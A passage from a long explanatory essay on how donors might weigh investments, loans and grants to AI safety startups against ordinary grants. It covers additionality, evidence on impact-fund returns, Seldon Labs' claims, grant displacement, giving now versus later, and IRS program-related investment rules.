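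The donor's money might still add something. Founders often let a popular round grow, so some of the $250,000 may increase the total raised. Apollo's seed round was oversubscribed, but without knowing the amounts, outsiders can't tell whether it grew. The donor may also replace an investor who would have voted against the mission, or bring expertise that the other investors lack. A donor who can't name the investor they are replacing or the help they will give should use a value near 0 for a.

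The donor's impact also depends on where the rejected $250,000 goes. A fund that backs only safety startups may invest it in another one, but an ordinary venture fund will probably invest it in a company that has nothing to do with safety, or in one that speeds up AI development.

### What research on investors has found

*Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* (Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues, 2020) reviews 64 works on how investors change companies. An investor can help a company do more of what it already does, or persuade it to improve how it works. In the paper's example, a manufacturer sells 10,000 solar panels a year, and each panel saves three tons of carbon dioxide over its life. An investment that raises production by 10% saves another 3,000 tons. So does persuading the company to recycle old panels, if that raises the saving from each panel by 10%.

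There is better evidence that investors can persuade companies to change. In five studies that counted how often companies did what shareholders asked, success rates ranged from 18% of 2,152 requests to 60% of 847. Companies agreed more readily to cheap changes, and to investors with larger stakes. A safety startup might likewise agree to publish its testing methods but refuse to give up a profitable line of capability evaluations. A donor with a small SAFE and no vote has far less influence than the large shareholders in these studies.

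There is only partial evidence that socially minded investors help companies grow faster. A lack of outside money is more likely to hold back small, young firms, and subsidised finance can help firms invest more. But Kölbel and colleagues found no study that traced every step from such an investor's money to a company's faster growth. They also expect investors to matter more where financial markets are less developed. AI safety startups are small and young, but many are raising money in San Francisco, where venture capital is plentiful.

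More demand for shares can also help founders by raising the price, so that they sell less of the company for the same money. One study in the review found that doubling the money flowing into venture funds raised the valuations of new investments by 7–21%. A single donor's cheque would increase that flow by far less.

The review found no evidence on whether one investor's example leads others to follow. Others may still follow, but the lack of evidence is a reason to discount claims that an investment "signalled" something to the market.

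Audrey Choi, replying to Brest and Born, argued that impact investors should care less about whether one investment was additional and more about how to bring about broad, rapid change. She has a point if many small investors together create a market that none of them could create alone. A later review, *The Impact of Sustainable Investing*, likewise treats building a field as a separate way for shareholders to have an impact. But each donor could still use the money elsewhere, and if the field would grow just as fast without their $100,000, the best alternative grant would do more good.

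#### Which company to pick

In *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, Green and Roth (2025) model investors competing to own companies that do good. They identify strategies that produce more impact and higher returns than the most common forms of social investing.

The usual approach of picking the company that would do the most good can go wrong when others would fund that company anyway. In a hypothetical case, two companies each need $1 million. Company A would do 10 units of good, and ordinary investors are keen to fund it. Company B would do 6, and nobody else will fund it. If the donor invests in A, the total good is 10 units, the same as if the donor had not invested at all. If the donor funds B, the total is 16, because other investors still fund A. Mission-minded investors who all choose A may also bid up its price, which lowers their own returns.

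Green and Roth also conclude that a company can sometimes have more impact by becoming more profitable than by directly increasing its social value. In the example, if B became profitable enough for ordinary investors to fund it, the donor's $1 million could go to a third company. This is the best theoretical argument for helping a safety startup find paying customers, though it fails if B has to drop its safety work to become profitable. A donor can't learn from the model how many safety startups resemble B.

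#### Do impact funds back companies that others would not?

*What Do Impact Investors Do Differently?* (Cole, Jeng and colleagues, 2023) compared 6,066 companies that had raised money from at least one impact investor with 204,640 that had raised it only from traditional investors. The impact investors were more likely to back companies in poorer areas and new industries, and were more patient.

But traditional investors took part in about 60% of the rounds that impact investors joined. The researchers assumed that if a traditional investor was in the round, another could have taken the impact investor's place. Based on patterns of co-investment, they judged that only about 12% of impact investors made investments that traditional investors wouldn't have made.

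Neither number can be used to estimate a. The 12% is a share of investors, not of dollars, and investors outside that group may still have made some additional investments. The remaining 40% of rounds had no traditional investor, but one might have invested if the impact investors had not.

Jason Rittenberg objects to the assumption about shared rounds, because an impact investor may have led the round or brought the others in. The researchers tested this by checking whether traditional investors changed where they invested after an impact investor they knew had raised a new fund, and found no significant change. Rittenberg replies that the test is designed to detect a lasting change of habits and could miss an investor who followed an impact fund into one good deal. He is right about the test, though he isn't a neutral critic, since his organisation, SSTI, has members among the funds in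 the study.

The study also suggests that investments with high additionality may succeed less often. Companies backed only by impact investors were 6.6 percentage points (about 40%) less likely to have a successful exit than those backed only by traditional investors, and their exits took 16 months longer. Companies with both kinds of investor succeeded about as often as those with only traditional investors. Some of the gap may come from location or industry rather than from the investors, but it fits Founders Pledge's warning that M tends to be low when a is high.

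Impact investors might instead add something after they invest. In a webinar summarised in Private Capital Research Institute's *The Measurement of Impact Investors in an Age of Skepticism*, Ben Roth, who worked on both of these studies, reported that employees' ratings of their companies fell after impact investors came in, as they did after traditional investors came in. Fund managers on the panel found the 12% result understandable. They said it's hard to build a large impact fund without investing alongside traditional investors, and that impact investors can bring richer investors to a company. Lerner, Lithell and Phillips found that companies with impact investors gave more favourable raises to minorities and rank-and-file workers. They take this as evidence that the social aims are sincere, but a company backed by a sincere investor might still have raised the money elsewhere.

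### What Seldon Labs said it had changed

Seldon Labs runs the for-profit accelerator that Luthien joined, a short programme that gives money and coaching to startups in AI security and assurance. It offered donors a SAFE in the accelerator itself through Manifund, with any returns going back to the donor's Manifund balance. Seldon said in its pitch that companies from its first batch, including Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, had together raised more than $10 million.

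When a commenter, Charbel-Raphael Segerie, asked about counterfactual impact, Seldon co-founder Esben Kran listed several effects, including at least $565,000 of direct investment that he credited to Seldon. That is less than 6% of the total in the pitch. The $565,000 isn't his estimate of everything Seldon achieved, but the gap shows how much asking about counterfactual impact can change a donor's view of a pitch.

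| Claim | How a donor could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| At least $565,000 of direct investment | Get the names, amounts and dates, then ask each investor how they found the company | Whether other investors would have taken their places |
| Workshop Labs' successful round | Ask Workshop Labs how much it had raised before Seldon helped, and who joined afterwards | Whether it would have raised the money a few months later |
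| Startups became PBCs with AI safety in their legal purpose | Read the incorporation documents, which are public in Delaware | Whether the founders had already planned this |
| New products and business models | Compare the startups' pitches from before and after | Whether the new plans are better for safety |
| Help with hiring, including a 1,000-person hackathon | Ask who got a job and how the company found them | Whether the company would have hired someone as good |
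| Blocking a "predatory investor" | Read the proposed terms and ask the founders if they would have signed | Whether the investor would have harmed the mission |

Kran wrote that the blocked investor may have had a 40% chance of destroying an impactful mission two years later. Blocking that investor could be the most valuable item on the list, but it's the hardest to verify. Even if the 40% is right, it applies only if the founders would have taken the money without Seldon's advice. If there was an even chance that they would have refused it anyway, Seldon removed a 20% risk.

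The claims can also overlap, because some of the $565,000 may have gone into Workshop Labs' round. Kran said Workshop Labs had independently reported that Seldon made the difference, which is better evidence than Seldon's word alone. But founders tend to give generous credit to people who helped them, so a donor should also talk to the investors.

Kran also said that Seldon's counterfactual impact seemed "radically higher" than that of an equivalent nonprofit accelerator. His list doesn't support this, since a nonprofit could also introduce founders to investors, help them hire and warn them about bad terms. He conceded that Seldon had less influence on the startups' strategies, because the founders had strong opinions.

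A donor considering the SAFE would also have to ask whether Seldon could have raised the money elsewhere, and count in b only the good that its startups would not have done without Seldon.

### Grants can replace other money too

A grant may have no impact if another grantmaker would have given the money anyway. Brest and Born think it obvious that grants can have impact, but their reason, that an ordinary investor wouldn't provide money on such terms, doesn't rule out other grantmakers. This matters in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving provides over half of the grants and funders tend to base a grant on the project's budget. If a nonprofit needs $500,000 and a donor gives it $200,000, a large funder that had planned to cover the full amount may give only $300,000. The nonprofit then has the same budget, so a_g is 0.

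The donor's money isn't wasted, though, because the large funder still has $200,000 for something else. To allow for this, a donor can add a term to the formula for a grant:

a_g × b_g + (1 − a_g) × f

Here f is the good that the other funder does with each dollar it saves. If a_g is 0.4, b_g is 1.5 and f is 0.8, the grant is worth 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08, rather than 0.6. A donor who trusts the large funder's judgment should therefore worry less about displacing its money.

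A donor can add the same term to an investment's value, but f will usually be much lower. An ordinary venture fund that loses its place in a round is unlikely to spend the money on reducing risks from AI, so f may be 0, or negative if the money goes to a company that speeds up AI. Comparing only a_g and a_i leaves out this advantage of grants.

The advantage shrinks when the other investors also care about safety. In a model of green investment by Wong and Yu (2024), competition for a limited supply of socially responsible capital reduces that capital's funding advantage and crowds out green projects. If safety funding works similarly, a donor who funds a company in place of a safety-minded investor may free that investor's money for another project that badly needs it.

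A grant can also replace private investment. Seldon Labs had received $53,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund over the previous year as well as money from private investors, so a grantmaker would want to know what the investors would have paid for without the grant. Brest and Born, like Tideline's *Catalytic Capital*, raise a further risk of subsidies. A startup that can give its monitor away because donors cover its costs may drive out a better monitor whose maker needs to charge for it.

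A donor can reduce the risk of displacing a grant by asking the nonprofit's main funder whether it would give less if the donor gave $200,000. Some funders deliberately leave part of a nonprofit's budget for others to fill, and money that fills that part is much more likely to add to the nonprofit's total funding.

### Would profit-seekers build safety companies anyway?

If others would do the profitable work anyway, mission-minded founders could leave it to them and concentrate on problems with no customers. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn says this argument has some merit but gives several reasons to doubt it.

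His main reason is that he thinks the market for safety products would take years to develop by itself. Some products are so necessary that somebody is bound to sell them, while others find buyers only after someone has built them and shown customers why they are useful. He thinks safety products were closer to the second kind in January 2026. He also thinks a purely commercial company would struggle to match the experience of people who have worked on AI safety for years, most of whom are at nonprofits or AI developers.

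Even with the right staff, a company without a safety mission might have no theory of its own about what could go wrong, and so wait for customers to report a failure. Hobbhahn also expects it to get sidetracked more easily than a company with such a mission. He adds that a few mission-driven companies could set standards for the rest of the industry.

There is a good case on the other side. One reader of Hobbhahn's post argued that some alignment work has a "negative alignment tax", meaning it makes AI more valuable to users instead of adding a cost. If so, companies have a selfish reason to pay for it. ServiceNow's work on monitoring agents and the venture investment in Goodfire suggest that ordinary companies and investors already see a market. A profit-seeking company can also hire experienced safety researchers if it pays them enough.

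Hobbhahn runs a company that would benefit if donors and investors accepted his view. There is also a tension in that view, because the clearer it becomes that a product will sell, the less it needs a mission-driven founder or a donor's money. He calls monitoring the most obvious candidate for a good safety product because he expects broad demand for it, but that demand also makes it the product others are most likely to build. The attack on Hugging Face and the Illinois audit law, which both came after he wrote, will probably lead ordinary companies to enter the market sooner.

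His argument is more convincing for features that customers don't ask for, such as catching an agent that is deliberately hiding something. A donor should therefore compare the startup's product with the one a profit-seeker would build, rather than with no product.

Suppose a startup's monitor would do one unit of good a year for five years. Without it, a commercial rival would appear after 18 months with a monitor that does 60% as much good. Over the five years the rival would provide 3.5 × 0.6 = 2.1 units, so the startup adds 2.9 units instead of 5, and its b should be 58% of what it would be with no rival. If the rival would arrive after six months and be just as good, the startup would add only half a unit.

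### Questions for a founder, and a range for a

Founders have reasons to shade their answers. They may tell investors that the round is nearly full, to hurry them along, and tell a donor who asks about additionality that they can't manage without them. It helps to ask about the round before explaining why it matters:

- How much are you raising, how much have investors committed in writing, and what is the least you could go ahead with?
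- Who would take my place if I dropped out, and whom have you turned away?
- What would you do with the last $200,000 that you couldn't do without it?
- What would change if I decided in three months instead of now?
- Which grantmakers have you asked, and what did they say?
- Who else is building this, and when will they have something to sell?
- Which help do you want from me that you couldn't get from someone who owns no shares?

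The lead investor and a funder who said no can confirm or correct most of the answers. The donor can then list what might happen without their money and estimate the probability of each outcome. In this invented example, the donor is considering investing $200,000 in a $2 million round.

| Without the donor's money | Cautious | Middle | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another investor supplies the $200,000 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
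| The startup raises $200,000 less | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Another investor also drops out, and the startup raises $600,000 less | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| **a** | **0.10** | **0.40** | **0.70** |

The donor calculates *a* by multiplying each loss by its probability, adding the results and dividing by $200,000. In the middle column, this gives (0.25 × $200,000 + 0.05 × $600,000) ÷ $200,000 = 0.40.

For the hypothetical startup from earlier, with b_i at 1.5 and returns worth 0.60, the investment is worth 0.75, 1.20 or 1.65 per dollar. Because this range includes 1, the donor should find out more before deciding, starting with whether another investor is really ready to provide the money. If the lead investor can name two who have already offered it, only the 0.75 in the cautious column is still plausible, and the investment falls short of 1.

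Help that improves the company, rather than giving it more money, doesn't fit into a, but the donor can value it separately. Suppose the company's work would do as much good as $3 million of the best alternative grant, and the donor's presence on the board raises the chance of that work happening by 2 percentage points. The help is then worth $60,000, which adds 0.30 per dollar to a $200,000 investment. This would raise even the cautious estimate to 1.05, so a donor who relies on it should have better evidence for the 2 points than the founder's enthusiasm.

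A donor who is still unsure can offer to fill whatever gap remains on the day the funding round is due to close. If the round fills without them, the startup didn't need their money, and they can give it elsewhere. But a donor who waits can't commit first or save the founders two months of fundraising, so this works best when other investors are already interested.

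## Valuing returns that can be given away again

More than half of the hypothetical startup's value came from its returns, which were worth 0.60 per dollar invested. That figure is the product of two guesses, an average multiple (M) of 1.5 and a value of 0.4 for each returned dollar (r).

### Working out M

Suppose a donor pays $100,000 for 1% of a startup. Three later rounds each sell about a fifth of the company, which shrinks the donor's share to roughly 0.5%. If a larger company then buys the startup for $500 million, the donor receives:

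0.5% × $500 million = $2.5 million

That is 25 times the original investment. If the chance of such a sale is 4%, and the donor gets nothing otherwise, then:

M = 4% × 25 = 1.0

So a 4% chance of a $500 million sale would only return the donor's money on average. An M of 1.5 would need a 6% chance, and nobody can reliably tell 4% from 6% for a company with five employees.

Smaller sales add less than they seem to. A $50 million sale should pay the donor $250,000, but later investors often have the right to get their money back first, which can leave little for anyone else.

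The average also doesn't show how often the donor ends up with nothing. With ten independent investments like this one, the chance that all of them fail is 0.96^10, or about 66%. With fifty, it is still 13%. A donor who supplies a tiny part of the field's money can accept those odds, because other donors will keep funding good work if the investments fail. But a donor who has promised to support a nonprofit shouldn't rely on the proceeds to do it.

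### Working out r

Suppose 80% of the proceeds reach charity after taxes, fees and legal costs. The money arrives in eight years, when a dollar does half as much good as it does today. Then:

r = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

If M is 1.0, the returns are worth 0.40 per dollar. The hypothetical startup's total would fall from 1.05 to 0.85, and the donor should make the alternative grant.

The 80% depends mainly on how the donor holds the shares. A donor-advised fund generally pays no tax on its gains, while a venture fund deducts its fees before paying out returns. Researchers usually report fund returns after fees, so a donor who bases M on their figures would count the fees twice by also subtracting them in r.

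A dollar that loses half its usefulness in eight years loses about 8.3% of it a year. The table shows r for other rates and delays, under the same assumption that 80% reaches charity.

| Yearly fall in what a dollar can do | Returned after 4 years | After 8 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 8.3% | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Delays are common. Cole and colleagues found that companies backed only by impact investors took 16 months longer to exit. Discounted at 8.3% a year, that delay would cut r from 0.40 to about 0.36.

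### What impact funds have earned

Impact funds, which aim for a social result as well as a profit, provide the closest evidence on M. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) compared 159 of them with 4,500 traditional venture and growth funds. All the funds started between 1995 and 2014, and the paper counted a fund as an impact fund only if it stated both aims.

| | Impact funds | Traditional funds |
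|---|---|---|
| Mean annual return | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| Median annual return | 6.4% | 7.4% |
| Mean multiple | 1.17 | 1.51 |
| Median multiple | 1.10 | 1.22 |

Once Barber and colleagues allowed for differences such as industry, region and starting year, impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points less a year.

The medians are much closer than the means, partly because 22 traditional funds from the dot-com boom of the late 1990s earned more than 100% a year, while only 14 of the impact funds started in that period. The boom doesn't explain the whole gap between impact and traditional funds. When the researchers ranked each fund against others from the same year and region, the median impact fund was at the 28th percentile. They had annual returns for only 76 of the impact funds and about a quarter of the traditional ones, and some of those funds were still running.

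Investors seem to have accepted part of this loss knowingly. Barber and colleagues studied about 24,000 decisions to invest in a fund, and estimated that investors were equally likely to choose an impact fund or a traditional one when the impact fund's expected return was 2.5–3.7 percentage points a year lower.

A fund for AI safety startups would differ from most of these impact funds. Only 6% of the impact funds focused on information technology, compared with 45% of the traditional funds, and 23% focused on Africa. A donor might reasonably use a multiple between the means for the two groups, which would make the returns worth 0.47 to 0.60 per dollar invested if r is 0.4. Using a multiple of 1.5 for the hypothetical startup therefore means assuming that an investor who cares about safety will do about as well as the average traditional fund.

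These comparisons don't fully adjust for risk. In *The Risk and Return of Impact Investing Funds*, Jeffers, Lyu and Posenau (2022) collected the cash flows of 94 impact funds between 1999 and 2017, leaving out funds that deliberately accepted lower returns. They used two measures of performance. When share prices are rising, one of them overstates the performance of investments that move strongly with the stock market. The gap between the two measures shows how strongly a fund moves with the market.

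Impact funds moved less with the market than venture funds did. After allowing for this, impact funds did worse than public shares by 45 cents per dollar invested, compared with 44 cents for American venture funds and 31 cents for other funds matched by type, size and starting year. The gap between the impact funds and the matched funds wasn't statistically significant. The journal version, *The risk and return of impact investing funds* (2024), also found that impact funds were less sensitive to the market.

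Much of the extra return on ordinary venture funds may therefore have been a reward for taking market risk while share prices rose. This matters to a donor because the money would arrive in a boom, when other donors are also rich. But both kinds of fund did much worse than public shares, so a donor who only wants more money to give later would probably do better with an index fund.

The 45 cents would also have changed the decision on Mind Ease, the anti-anxiety app. Its total return of 30% assumed a fair market return. If the investment had done as badly as the average impact fund in this sample, the total would have been −15%, and the investor should have donated the money instead.

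Some evidence is more favourable. FaithInvest, which promotes investment by religious groups, describes an analysis in which impact funds beat other funds in five of the seven starting years it covered. But the impact funds were members of two industry networks, and successful managers may be more likely to join. Jeffers and colleagues also cite a large impact investor that beat the market by 15% over nearly seven decades. That may be because capital doesn't move freely between countries, an advantage that startups in San Francisco can't offer investors.

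Almost nothing is known yet about the returns of funds that invest in AI safety startups, because most of the companies are less than five years old and a venture fund usually takes about ten years to pay out. Goodfire may make its investors a lot of money, but the sale to OpenAI didn't happen, and one successful company is weak evidence about M, which has to count the failures too. Any return quoted for this kind of fund is probably based on the price of shares that nobody has sold.

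### Giving now or giving later

Some philanthropists dispute the assumption that a dollar given later does less good. The economist Philip Trammell developed much of the case for waiting, known as patient philanthropy. His *Philanthropy timing and the hinge of history* (2020) names three considerations: the return on investments, the chance that the donor's values will change, and whether there are unusually good opportunities now that will soon disappear.

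At 7% a year, money doubles in about ten years. A donor who waits also learns which research worked, and may find better organisations to fund. Someone who gave to AI safety in 2017 had far fewer groups to choose from than a donor has now.

The value of having returns to give later also depends on when other donors will give. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models funders who support the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the patient funders save all their money until the impatient ones have run out. In AI safety, money may instead be scarcer now than later, because many of the richest future donors hold shares they can't yet sell, however impatient they are to give.

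Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, points out that poor people who receive cash today could invest it in the same index fund a philanthropist would use. Waiting on their behalf therefore makes sense only if the donor is a better judge of when to spend the money. A nonprofit can likewise keep part of a grant in reserve, so a donor who trusts its managers can let them decide when to spend it. Even *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which argues for waiting in global health, acknowledges that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

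#### How fast to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more complicated model. One funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence over AI developers. Unspent money grows. Each additional dollar spent in a year achieves less than the last, and research can go out of date. The funder wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well but doesn't know when AGI will arrive.

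The best plan spent about 25–35% of the money each year for the rest of the decade if the median date for AGI was 2030, and about 5–15% if it was 2050. At the time, funders were spending at most 3%.

Donors who spend at these rates can put little of their money into startup shares. Ignoring growth, a donor who spends 30% of their remaining money each year has only 6% of the original sum left after eight years, so they could tie up about 6% at most for that long. At 10% a year, they could tie up about 43%.

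The results depend heavily on the inputs. Cook and Corlouer say their model handles research by people outside the funder's control poorly, and it holds features such as diminishing returns constant over time. It also treats all funders as one, so it doesn't show how a small donor should respond to the others. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* describes another model, in which the recommended spending rate is only about 3% a year in the decades around the median date.

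#### The dispute over saving for an intelligence explosion

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (July 2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argued that large donors should save most of their money for an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. They think investments could plausibly return 10 to 100 times the money, and donors could then buy research from AI systems without finding and managing people. They also raise several objections, including that new donors could crowd out existing ones and that good philanthropy might need years of practical experience that AI can't shorten. They think the case is much weaker for small donors.

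Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that MacAskill's draft suggested spending around 5% of a large donor's budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks it should be 30–50%, mainly because other donors already own AI shares that will rise too. In the post's example, a donor who gives $1 billion now supplies half of the year's funding. If the donor waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, other donors' money has also grown tenfold, to $1 trillion a year, and the donor supplies 1%. These numbers are extreme, and a smaller share of the funding needn't mean proportionally less good. But even a very high M may not make up for a fall in r if the same boom causes both.

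Carol N also argues that organisations need time to learn what works and to build trust, so grants now create better things to fund later. A reader of the post quotes a harsher objection from Mowshowitz, who thinks that by the time the money arrives, people will have either lost already or solved the problem with plenty of funding. Carol N replied that MacAskill expects futures in which humanity survives to vary enormously in value. If he is right, a donor could still do a lot of good after the danger of extinction has passed.

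#### What the dispute means for r

The halving in the r calculation could come from new donations alone. If 5% of the giving that Berger expects from the AI listings went to AI safety, the field's grants would roughly double from their expected 2026 level. If a dollar's usefulness is inversely proportional to total funding, that doubling would cut it by about half.

That calculation leaves out the chance that the money arrives too late. If there is a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives first and makes a returned dollar useless, r falls to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. If MacAskill is right and a dollar buys three times as much useful work as today, r is instead 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. A donor's views about AI can therefore change the value of the returns more than anything they learn about the startup, so they should settle on a range for r before meeting any founders.

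Values below 1 seem more plausible for a small donor, who can usually find a good grant for all their money today and so has less reason to wait for better opportunities.

### When the money comes back

A high average return is less useful if the money arrives in the wrong circumstances.

| What happens | The startup's shares | How useful a returned dollar would be |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives within three years | Perhaps valuable on paper, but hard to sell | Very useful, but the donor probably can't get it in time |
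| AI advances fast and the startup is sold early | Valuable | Useful, though other donors may be rich too |
| AI share prices crash | Worth little | Very useful, because grant budgets shrink |
| AI advances slowly | Sold late, perhaps for a modest price | Moderately useful, with time to spend it well |

The second case is best for an investor. A serious accident could bring it about by making companies buy safety products while there is still time to fund research. A donor who has kept cash does best in the third case.

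The right use for the money also depends on when powerful AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that building up AI safety research in China is worth more if powerful AI is a long way off, while detailed plans that use current techniques are worth more if it is close. But some work that is slow to produce results has to start early, so a donor can't leave all of it until the money comes back.

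Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, has faced the first case in practice. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that the world needs his philanthropy more if AI advances faster, and that he can give more when his investments do well. But he concedes that the policy doesn't work well if timelines are very short, because his shares are illiquid. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he named liquidity and cryptocurrency prices as limits on them. A donor with a small stake in a testing startup would probably have more trouble selling than Tallinn, since fewer people want to buy such shares before an exit.

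The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures invested in Anthropic's first two large rounds and also gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Its stated $100 million limit for 2026 covers both investments and grants.

Macroscopic shows how one organisation can invest money and give away the returns, but it hasn't published how much it made on Anthropic or how much of its giving those gains paid for. It had assets of around $200 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* (the nonprofit's name at the time), so it was already rich before most of Anthropic's growth.

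Anthropic's returns are a poor guide to what safety startups will earn. Anthropic sells general-purpose AI that almost any business can use, while a company that tests models for deception may have ten possible customers. In February 2026, Anthropic's valuation was about 300 times Goodfire's. People also cite Anthropic because it succeeded, so using it to estimate M would leave out all the failures. Tallinn also believes Anthropic could have raised the same money without him and Moskovitz, which would put a_i near 0.

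### What binds an investor to give the money away

A donor who invests their own money can drop the plan to give it away at any time. If the chance of that is 5% each year, there is only about a 66% chance that the money will still be going to charity after eight years, and an r of 0.4 falls to 0.27. A public pledge may help them keep to the plan, but it usually has no legal force.

Creditors can also claim the returns before the donor gives them away. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had promised to give away most of his fortune, led Anthropic's $580 million second funding round, according to EA Forum's *Anthropic*. After his company FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold the shares to repay customers and other creditors.

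Giving the money to a charity before investing it prevents both problems. Any returns to a donor-advised fund or a Manifund balance have to go to charity. But the donor could recommend an art museum instead of AI safety, and US law doesn't set a deadline for an individual account to pay out. A nonprofit like Macroscopic is more constrained because its legal purpose limits what it can fund, although its board can still change its priorities within that purpose.

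MacAskill and Davidson discuss a stricter option, in which a donor irrevocably gives the money to an independent foundation with a written constitution. This protects the money if the donor's judgment gets worse, but also stops the donor from redirecting it if their judgment improves. Coefficient has instead promised its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so r for those investments depends mostly on how much good mosquito nets do compared with the best AI safety grant.

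Most donors could more simply hold the investment in a donor-advised fund and give the sponsor written instructions that name the cause, a successor to recommend grants if the donor dies or loses interest, and a deadline for paying out any cash the account receives.

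## Choosing between a gift, a loan and a share

A donor who lends $100,000 to a startup that stays small may get all of it back, while a SAFE in the same company may never pay anything. The choice of instrument therefore affects both the average multiple (M) and how soon the money returns. A loan can also affect the startup's work, because the startup needs income by a certain date to repay it.

| Instrument | What the money buys | If the work succeeds | If it fails | When it fits |
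|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to a nonprofit | Work on its mission | The donor gets no money back | The money is gone | No customer will pay |
| Grant to a company | A defined public task, such as a free set of tests | The public gets the result | The company returns what it hasn't spent | A company has the right staff for work it can't sell |
| Recoverable grant | The same work as a grant | The grantee repays it once, say, sales reach $1 million | It stays a gift | Sales are possible but unlikely |
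| Convertible grant | Time to find out whether there is a business | It becomes shares if the team starts a company | It stays a gift | The team hasn't chosen a legal form |
| Low-interest loan | Cash for a fixed period | The borrower repays it | The donor claims what is left, like other creditors | Income is on its way |
| Revenue share | A percentage of sales, up to a limit | The company pays it off quickly | Payments stop when sales do | Sales are steady but a buyout is unlikely |
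| SAFE | Shares at a later round | The stake may be worth many times its cost | Usually nothing is left | The company expects to raise more money |
| Priced shares | Part of the company now, often with a vote | The stake may be worth many times its cost | Creditors come first | Investors can agree on a price |

Individuals can use any of these with their own money, although US startups normally sell SAFEs and shares only to people whose income or wealth is above a certain level. Individuals can't deduct a gift made directly to a company. Foundations and donor-advised funds face more rules.

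### Loans compared with shares

Suppose a donor puts $100,000 into a small testing company through a loan, a revenue share or a SAFE. The loan carries no interest and is due after two years, but the company repays double if someone buys it before then. The revenue share pays the donor 3% of sales until they have received $150,000, and any balance is due if the company is sold. The SAFE has a post-money cap of $10 million.

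| What happens (invented numbers) | Loan | Revenue share | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger company buys it for $50 million after 18 months | $200,000 | $150,000 | About $500,000 |
| It sells $1 million a year for five years and never raises another round | $100,000 | $150,000 | Nothing yet |
| It closes in the first year with no sales or assets | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The SAFE does best if the company is sold for a large sum, but the other two do better if it becomes a modest business, as many testing companies probably will.

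The loan terms come from a real deal. Manifund's *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI* describes a loan to Ink & Switch, a research group that designs software. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* puts the loan at $400,000. The money came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a pooled charitable fund that has raised more than $30 million.

A loan like this can give up surprisingly little. If there is a 90% chance of repayment, and a dollar loses 8.3% of its usefulness each year, the returns are worth:

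0.9 × 0.917² ≈ 0.76

That is more than the 0.60 for the hypothetical startup's shares, so the loan only has to do 0.24 of direct good per dollar to match the alternative grant. But the loan will also do less direct good, because the borrower can't use the money for research that brings in no income before the loan falls due.

AISTOF also put $400,000 into Equistamp, which supplies engineers to AI safety organisations. Equistamp wanted the money to cover its costs while it waited for clients to pay. It chose a SAFE, according to Manifund's *Operating capital for AI safety evaluation infrastructure*, and a commenter objected that a profitable company could use a bank instead. A loan does seem to suit a temporary gap better, since a profitable company may never need the funding round that would turn a SAFE into shares. But with a SAFE, Equistamp doesn't have to repay the money by a fixed date,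 and charity will gain if the company grows.

Manifund generally prefers to fund companies through loans and investments rather than grants, especially at $100,000 or more, because it thinks loans and investments encourage founders to spend carefully. That seems reasonable for ordinary running costs, but it is less convincing for a public task that will never earn money, where having to repay could push the company toward other work.

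### What counts as a program-related investment

A private foundation is a charity that gets its money from a few sources, often one family. It can make a loan, guarantee someone else's loan or buy shares as a program-related investment (PRI). The US tax authority, the IRS, sets three tests:

1. The main purpose has to be one of the foundation's charitable purposes.
2. Making money can't be a significant purpose.
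3. Influencing legislation or elections can't be a purpose at all.

For the second test, the IRS considers whether investors who care only about profit would probably invest on the same terms. An oversubscribed seed round is therefore hard to justify as a PRI, because the investors who were turned away would have accepted those terms. A donor asks a similar question when estimating a_i.

A foundation can make a program-related investment (PRI) on the same terms as other investors. The IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)* gives the example of a recycling company that has attracted a few environmentally minded investors but can't raise enough from anyone else. A foundation that buys shares in the company on the same terms as those investors is making a PRI, even if the shares could earn a high return.

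In an example closer to AI safety, a drug company could develop a vaccine for a disease that mostly affects poor people, but the expected profit is too low. A foundation buys shares in a subsidiary that will do the work. In return, the subsidiary agrees to sell the vaccine to poor people at a price they can afford and to publish its research promptly, though it can patent the vaccine and charge other customers the market rate. A safety startup might also sell its monitor to banks while giving it to researchers for free and publishing the tests behind it.

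Investing to give doesn't qualify as a PRI. In another IRS example, a foundation that buys $100,000 of ordinary shares and spends the dividends on charity hasn't made a PRI, because only the income helps the charitable purpose. A foundation therefore can't base a PRI on M × r, however large it is.

An evaluations company also needs to describe its purpose carefully. US law allows charities for "testing for public safety", but the IRS leaves that phrase out of its list of purposes for PRIs. Scientific research is on the list, so it would probably be a safer basis. The final rules in the Federal Register (2016) say that being a public benefit corporation doesn't settle whether an investment qualifies, either way. They do treat a suitable exit condition as useful evidence of a charitable purpose. For example, a foundation might agree at the start to sell its shares once ordinary investors are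 willing to fund the company.

#### How a PRI counts toward payout

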